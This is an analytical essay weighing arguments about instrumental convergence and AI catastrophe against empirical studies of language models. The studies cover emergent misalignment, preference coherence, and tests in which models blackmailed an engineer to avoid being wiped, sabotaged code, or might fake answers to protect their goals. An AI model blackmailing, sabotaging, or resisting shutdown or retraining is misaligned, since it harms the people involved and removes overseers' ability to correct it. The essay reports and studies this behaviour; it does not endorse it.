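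Turner and colleagues prove more general results of this kind. Roughly, if one state has more options than another, it has at least as much power under most rearrangements of the rewards, and moving towards more options tends to be optimal. "Most" here refers to rearrangements of rewards, not to the AI systems people will build.

Thorstad raises three objections to using Turner and colleagues' results as evidence of catastrophe. One is that the results are mainly about avoiding shutdown, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would go on to gather resources at everybody else's expense. An AI that wants to save whales might also keep its options open, and could use them to save whales.

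Another objection is that the argument seems to make the problem too easy to solve. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland had 100 states and two rooms remained outside it, an AI with random rewards would like a Dreamland state best about 98% of the time. If a sensible AI would treat all 100 states as much the same, we can't count them separately, but then we also can't conclude much from shutdown counting as only one state.

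Thorstad's last objection is that even if an agent's values could be rearranged badly in many ways, it doesn't follow that the agent could easily have turned out bad. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those two values would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list would create many more bad arrangements. But he would be no more likely to have become a criminal, because his values came from his upbringing and his capacity to learn, not from random rearrangement. This seems right, and it means that how an AI turns out depends on its training. Training could still go wrong, but we can't tell how often by counting rearrangements.

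### Whether the danger is in the plans

Some people, including Zack Davis, argue that we don't need to know an AI's goals, because the danger is in the space of possible plans. Rob Bensinger gave a more detailed version in 2023. Suppose we pick a plan at random from all the plans that would achieve some very difficult feat, giving shorter plans more weight. On this view, the plan would probably be deadly to humans, even if the feat itself were harmless.

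Bensinger claims that most successful *plans* for a hard task are dangerous. Turner distinguishes this from instrumental convergence, the claim that most *goals* favour similar actions. He replies that the danger still depends on how the AI chooses plans. In his example, someone stands in a hallway with a room of apples at one end and a room of bananas at the other, both behind one-way doors. The building prevents them from eating both fruits within the next minute, but it doesn't determine which they will choose.

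Similarly, suppose the best plan for a task has a 90% chance of success but would kill people, while the best safe plan has an 80% chance. An AI that cares only about success will choose the deadly plan, and one that refuses to kill will choose the safe one. The ten-point difference is part of what Turner calls the *alignment tax*, the reduction in performance from doing the task safely. Whether an AI accepts that reduction depends on the AI, even though the world determines its size. Supposing that an AI picks plans at random, with extra weight for short ones, also assumes something about how it chooses. The danger would be in the task itself only if no safe plan could work at all.

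One commenter replied that a fact about most plans could still be a good explanation of an outcome, even if other outcomes are possible in principle. Suppose you try to trap more than 55% of the particles in a gas on one side of two equal containers by closing the opening between them. You will fail, because even with only 10,000 particles, the chance of succeeding is less than one in a billion billion. You could in principle succeed by tracking the particles and opening and closing the gap at the right moments, but the fact that almost no arrangements are that uneven still explains why you will fail. In the same way, if nearly all programs that led to the invention of a device for uploading minds would also kill everybody, that might explain why a particular AI that invented one killed everybody.

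This is a good reply to anyone who says only that a safe plan is *possible*. The commenter didn't claim that the two cases are alike, though, and they differ in an important way. We can predict the gas because the particles mix thoroughly and nobody steers them, whereas developers steer what an AI learns, however imperfectly, and can test whether it prefers harmful plans. Applying the comparison to AI therefore requires evidence that developers' efforts affect the outcome as little as an ordinary person closing a gap affects the gas.

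### Whether a rational agent must keep its goals

Gallow finds goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. A paperclip maximiser usually has a reason to keep its goal, as Häggström argued, but not every agent does. Gallow imagines a machine that wants to press the left-hand button as often as possible, but pressing the right-hand button would make it want to press that one instead. If the machine instead wanted to have a different goal by tomorrow, keeping its current goal would guarantee failure.

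Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) make a more general objection in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They distinguish *means-rationality* (taking suitable means to your ends) from *ends-rationality* (choosing your ends for good reasons). Instrumental convergence concerns only means-rationality. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal is not failing to take the means required for any goal it has, because it no longer has the abandoned goal.

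The forum discussion *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* includes a simplified version of one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day but doesn't press the button, and on the second day she stops painting. According to the paper's argument, she was never instrumentally irrational, because she worked towards the goal while she had it and had no reason to paint after she lost it.

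A critic replies that she was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and knew that she wouldn't get one without pressing it. The paper's answer is that means-rationality allows you to set yourself up to fail at a goal if you will no longer have that goal when you fail. The critic objects that irrationality consists in not taking a necessary means to what you want, rather than in failing to get it, and that keeping the goal was a necessary means to a blue wall.

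The critic seems right if wanting a blue wall means wanting the wall to *be* blue, regardless of what you want later. Another commenter makes a similar point with paperclips. Suppose an AI can make 10 paperclips today and keep its goal, or make 10 today and switch to wanting cakes. If it cares only about today's output, the options are equally good. If it wants as many paperclips as possible over its lifetime and could make 10 more tomorrow, it makes 20 paperclips by keeping its goal and 10 by switching.

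Southan replied that the argument isn't limited to shortsighted agents, and that an agent can have a goal without caring about it in this lasting way. He conceded that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it and is usually rational, and claimed only that abandoning it isn't *irrational*. He also found it plausible that real AI systems will have preferences that lead them to protect their goals, but said this would be an extra assumption about those systems, not something that follows from instrumental rationality alone.

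If we define a goal as something an agent wants to happen even if the agent later stops wanting it, a means-rational agent will have a reason to keep its goals in most situations. We still need evidence that AI systems have goals of that kind. One commenter noted that an agent could instead value satisfying whatever goal it had at each moment. Such an agent wouldn't protect its present goal and, if it could, would switch at once to one that was very easy to achieve.

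## What observations of AI systems show about the empirical claims

Whether training gives AI systems lasting goals, consistent preferences or a wish to survive is an empirical question. Researchers have run many experiments on language models to study it since 2025, but people disagree about whether any such experiment could provide evidence against the most pessimistic predictions.

### Whether predictions of catastrophe can be tested

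In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that no observation could refute the theory in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that AI systems trained by anything like current methods will have preferences very different from ours and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

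The three critics founded Mechanize, a company that sells leading AI labs simulated work tasks for training models. Its long-term goal is to make it possible to automate all valuable work in the economy. Their launch statement, *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), puts the world's wages at around $60 trillion a year. The three would lose a great deal if governments acted on the book's conclusion, which is a reason to check their argument carefully but not to reject it.

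Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that also makes predictions about AI systems that precede superintelligence, not for evidence from a superintelligence that already exists. The online appendix to Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists six kinds of misbehaviour by AI models, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery, and presents them as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that humans do all these things, so the list fits a theory of "human drives" better. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that a model trained to seem friendly would seem friendly whatever it wanted. Barnett and colleagues object that good behaviour then hardly seems to count against the book's theory, and that the same reasoning could cast suspicion on a coworker's kindness.

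The objection about good behaviour is partly right. Suppose you are 50% confident in the alien drives theory, you think a certain test has a 20% chance of revealing blackmail, and you would become 60% confident if it did. If the test reveals none, your confidence must fall slightly, to 47.5%, because 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 47.5% = 50%. Anyone who counts blackmail as evidence for the theory must count its absence as evidence against it, though perhaps only weak evidence.

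The human drives theory needs the same scrutiny. Humans have done almost everything at some time, so the theory's defenders would have to say in advance what behaviour would count as alien. S.K., a forum user who answered the essay point by point, mentions GPT-4o's obsession with spirals as a drive that people struggle to explain. S.K. also points out that human drives are not always reassuring, since the Nazis had them.

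S.K. has a good answer to one of the main points in the essay by Barnett and colleagues, that people rarely if ever catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone. No existing model could survive without humans or take over the world, so a model that wanted to would gain nothing by trying. Both theories so far predict few such plots today. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on a repost of the essay argued that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical, because the dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems. For example, if a person can think of a way to deceive the people training a model, a future model might think of it too. This is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but we can't use logic to determine how likely training is to produce a model that would want to deceive anyone.

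A claim can be untestable without being true by definition. Nobody will ever know whether Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs on his head when he died, but the claim that he did is about his head, and it could be false. Similarly, the book's prediction that a superintelligence built with current methods would kill everybody is synthetic, because we can describe one that spares everybody and still use the words correctly. The prediction would become a definition only if its defenders met such a machine and denied that it was a real superintelligence.

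Other claims are hard to test for now. In 1705 the astronomer Edmond Halley correctly predicted that a comet would return in 1758. He died in 1742, before it returned, but his prediction was empirical from the start. People had good reason to take it seriously while they waited, because it relied on Isaac Newton's theory of gravity, which had already explained the motions of planets and moons. Barnett and colleagues are asking for similar support. That seems fair to ask of anyone who is nearly certain of catastrophe, but less fair to ask of someone who says only that the risk is serious, since not knowing what training does is itself a reason to worry.

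One part of the book's theory already applies to current models. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers don't get what they train for, just as evolution selected humans for reproduction but produced creatures that like ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can change only genes, while training adjusts every connection in a network and so should control the result much more closely. A commenter on the forum answered that developers write fairly simple rules for scoring and updating the model, which could easily be encoded in DNA, and don't choose each adjustment themselves. Experiments on what training does can be more informative than this comparison.

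### Whether more capable models have better values

If intelligence leads to good values, more capable models should behave better even without extra safety training. This prediction is hard to check because companies usually improve a model's abilities and its safety training together.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, or trained it further, on examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, for instance telling users to electrocute themselves and advocating human eradication (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*). Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

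Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate of bad answers depended heavily on the questions. It was about 20% on eight questions that the original researchers picked after seeing which gave interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions they had chosen in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and twelve open models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and had both complete 240 sentences. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the twelve open models did so in both training runs. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable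 numbers that make up a network. Across all the models, larger ones tended to show more emergent misalignment, with a correlation of 0.67.

This is evidence against the idea that greater ability protects a model's values. It doesn't show that larger models have worse values to begin with, because a larger model may learn more from any training, good or bad. The sample is also small, and size is only a rough guide to ability.

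Stopping the training early usually prevented the damage. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after 8 of the 40 training steps, before its other answers got worse. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports less success with a different method. They trained a model on risky financial advice using various schedules for how fast it learned, and none taught it the advice equally well with much less misalignment. The two results may be compatible, because Schreiber and Goldstein measured whether a model could write insecure code, while Zhang and colleagues measured the model's error on examples, which can keep falling after a skill has levelled off.

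Zhang and colleagues also trained models on answers from a chemistry forum. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most upvoted answers did too, though to a lesser degree. The second result gives some support to Yudkowsky and Soares, since nobody who trains a model on popular chemistry answers is trying to make it misbehave.

Emergent misalignment could also help test Railton's hypothesis that removing a system's ethical responsiveness would damage its other abilities. Domingues and colleagues have built a set of 3,202 test items suitable for this, which covers eight kinds of bad behaviour and comes with separate measures of ability. They used it on eight models and thirteen sets of training data. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in very different ways, so "better values" may not be a single quantity.

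The choice of behaviours also matters, because one of the eight is hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods as facts. Ranking models' values by a list that included hallucination would make more capable models look more virtuous partly because they know more. Domingues and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing each model with itself before fine-tuning and checking whether it has lost ability.

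Training can improve a model's values as well as worsen them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at the AI company Anthropic with fictional dilemmas in which a model could achieve its goal unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. The researchers tried several kinds of extra training on the model Claude Sonnet 4.

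| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with more reasoning about ethics in the answers | About 3% |

Training the model to advise *users* who faced ethical dilemmas worked equally well, with about a twenty-eighth as much text. That model also did better on a broader audit than models trained on dilemmas like those in the test. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants its models to follow, and on stories about well-behaved AI systems, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

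These results suggest that better values in newer models needn't be a by-product of intelligence. Claude Opus 4 was more prone to this misbehaviour than Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model of the same generation. Claude Opus 4.5, a later and more capable model, scored 0%, but Anthropic had changed its training by then. More directly, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on earlier.

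*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested nine models under pressure to give wrong answers to factual and moral questions. More capable models gave in less often on factual questions (a correlation of −0.78), but not on moral ones (0.03). The factual result follows partly from the study's definition of capability as accuracy on the factual questions, since a model that knows an answer is harder to mislead about it. The moral result doesn't have that problem, but a study of only nine models could easily miss a moderate correlation.

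*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models agree more with people about life-and-death dilemmas, though a tenfold increase in size changes the measure by a factor of only about 1.26. Yet Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, used a questionnaire about moral concerns and found that more capable models differed more from a representative sample of people, and from one another. Both studies measure distance from human opinion, and whether a smaller distance means better values depends on whether the people are right.

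*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) graded the moral explanations of thirteen models on psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale, which ranks appeals to principle above appeals to punishment or convention. None of eight measures of ability, such as the length and complexity of the answers, reliably predicted a model's grade. These are weak measures of intelligence, and thirteen models are too few to separate the effects of all eight. The scale also assesses how a model justifies its answers, so a model could get top marks and still act without regard for morality.

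### Whether more capable models have more coherent preferences

If greater ability pushes AI systems towards maximising expected utility, a more capable model's choices should be more consistent with one another. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Utility Engineering*, using 23 models and 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed a model two events at a time, asked which it would prefer and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the options reversed, in case a model favoured whichever came first.

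They then fitted a utility function to each model's answers. Since models don't always answer the same way, the method gives each event a range of utilities in the shape of a bell curve, with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses event *x* over event *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²)),

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. If *x* has an average utility of 1, *y* has an average of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

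Larger models made more decisive choices, and utility functions fit those choices better. Circular preferences were also rarer in larger models, appearing in fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three events for the largest ones.

The utility model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted could easily have failed to predict the choices, so fitting it did not assume their conclusion. Any behaviour maximises some utility function over whole histories, but this model requires each event to keep the same bell curve of utility in every comparison. It has only 1,000 numbers with which to predict the choices between 124,750 possible pairs of events. The result about circular preferences could also have come out differently. A model that answered at random would be circular a quarter of the time, because two of the eight ways to choose between each pair in a set of three events are circular.

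The evidence for completeness is weaker, because the models weren't allowed to say that they had no preference. Suppose a model has a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album, but a quirk of its training makes it name the egg 90% of the time. The experiment would record a strong preference for the egg. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisive answers as a sign of "emerging completeness" but acknowledge that such answers could still be arranged at random. Slightly improving one option could reveal preferential gaps.

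Consistent answers also need not express values. A program that always picks the description that comes first in the alphabet would make decisive choices that are never circular, but it wouldn't care about anything. Language models clearly respond to what the descriptions mean, but they might, for example, be picking whichever event sounds more pleasant. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". Their experiment relies mainly on the models' stated preferences, so this conclusion would be more convincing if the models also acted on those preferences when given work to do.

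A 2026 study approaches coherence through mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving unpredictably. They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its answers vary around their average. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9. Both have the same total error, but only the first makes the same mistake every time. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. It is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second.

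The researchers tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Within one family of models, larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions but less consistent errors on the hardest, though the researchers call the second trend noisy. They suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

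Error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can make a model look less coherent when it has become more predictable. If a model's squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and its variance from 2 to 1, its answers vary less, but its error-incoherence rises from 20% to 50%. The measure is also weak evidence about goals. A student who guesses on hard exam questions will give inconsistent wrong answers but may still be determined to become a doctor.

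The two studies are therefore compatible. Larger models seem to give more consistent answers when asked which of two simple events they prefer, while their mistakes on very hard problems may become less consistent. The predictions about determined maximisers require a model to pursue one aim through weeks of difficult work, and neither result shows whether a model would do that.

### Whether capable models try to survive or keep their goals

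Instrumental convergence suggests that capable agents with very different goals will try to keep running and protect their goals. Researchers test this by giving a model a task and some tools, letting it learn that somebody plans to replace it or change its goal, and recording what it does.

Some models have behaved as the theory suggests. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the research by Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of trials. In one example, a model whose assigned goal was to serve American interests learned that an employee was about to wipe it. It reasoned that being decommissioned would stop it from serving those interests, and that it could use the employee's affair to prevent him from wiping it. The same reasoning applies to Russell's coffee-fetching robot.

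Kutasov and colleagues offer another explanation. They think that the model's safety training hadn't prepared it for such a situation, so it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in that story would do. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in one scenario had a name other than Claude, and training on stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced misbehaviour. Both findings fit this explanation. But a model that blackmails people because it is imitating science fiction is still dangerous, and it may also be reasoning instrumentally, since fictional AIs often do.

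In these tests, the researchers gave the model a strong goal, a threat to that goal and an unethical way to remove the threat. This is a good way to find out whether a model will ever resort to blackmail, but it doesn't show how often the model would do so in ordinary work. In terms of Thorstad's three claims, a high rate of blackmail is some evidence that models pursue things that help them achieve their goals, but not that they would go as far as disempowering humanity.

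Every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail entirely in this evaluation, so a capable model doesn't *have* to fight for survival whenever it gets the chance. But a low blackmail rate can also mislead, since a model might behave well because it recognises a famous test. Kutasov and colleagues ruled this out in their main experiments by using models whose initial training ended before the scenario became public, but newer models' training data may include descriptions of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had a blackmail rate near zero after training on similar scenarios, yet it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those scenarios.

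A model that passes the blackmail test may still behave badly elsewhere. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes leading 2026 models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. Because such behaviour is not in itself an attempt to survive, it supports a general concern about alignment more than it supports instrumental convergence.

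These results are weaker evidence about whether models protect their goals from changes. A model might give the answers its trainers expect in order to keep training from changing its goals. Häggström's paperclip maximiser would have a reason to do this, but so would a model whose goal was to help its users and that expected further training to make it less helpful. If researchers found a model doing this, they would still have to find out which goals it was protecting and whether other capable models did the same.

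### From current models to superintelligence

Experiments on current models can refute some universal claims. A model that understands a threat of shutdown and doesn't resist is a counterexample to the claim that any AI able to understand such a threat will resist it. Likewise, a model that calls blackmail unethical and does it anyway is a counterexample to the claim that any AI able to explain why blackmail is wrong will avoid it. But claims about superintelligence concern machines far more capable than the models in these experiments, so applying the results to those machines requires a further premise that the same patterns will continue.

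Trends found in smaller models don't always continue in larger ones. Schreiber and Goldstein mention an earlier study of emergent misalignment in models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, where larger models tended to be *less* misaligned (a correlation of −0.63, which was not statistically significant). Extending that trend would have led people to expect even larger models to be safer still, but when Schreiber and Goldstein tested models with up to 671 billion parameters, they found the opposite trend.

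AI systems' opportunities will change as well as their abilities. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill us, and that the methods then have to work the first time on a system that could. Barnett and colleagues doubt the divide will be so sharp. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but not powerful enough to take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar stage, in which people can notice problems and correct them. They also argue that language models have become much more controllable since GPT-1 through this kind of correction.

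The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues give some support to both sides. Anthropic found a serious problem, identified a likely cause and greatly reduced the misbehaviour, as Barnett and colleagues would expect. But the most obvious remedy, training on scenarios like the test, hid the problem more than it solved it, and a developer who relied on the test alone might not have noticed. Kutasov and colleagues write that aligning superintelligent models "is still an unsolved problem", and they don't know whether their methods will keep working as models become more capable.

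More useful evidence would come from watching how models behave as people gradually give them more power, such as larger budgets or less supervision. If a model behaved well when it had little power and worse with each increase, the absence of plots today would be much less reassuring. If its behaviour stayed the same even when it had a lot to gain from misbehaving and no sign that anyone was testing it, Yudkowsky and Soares's position would be harder to defend. Both sides could state their predictions in advance.
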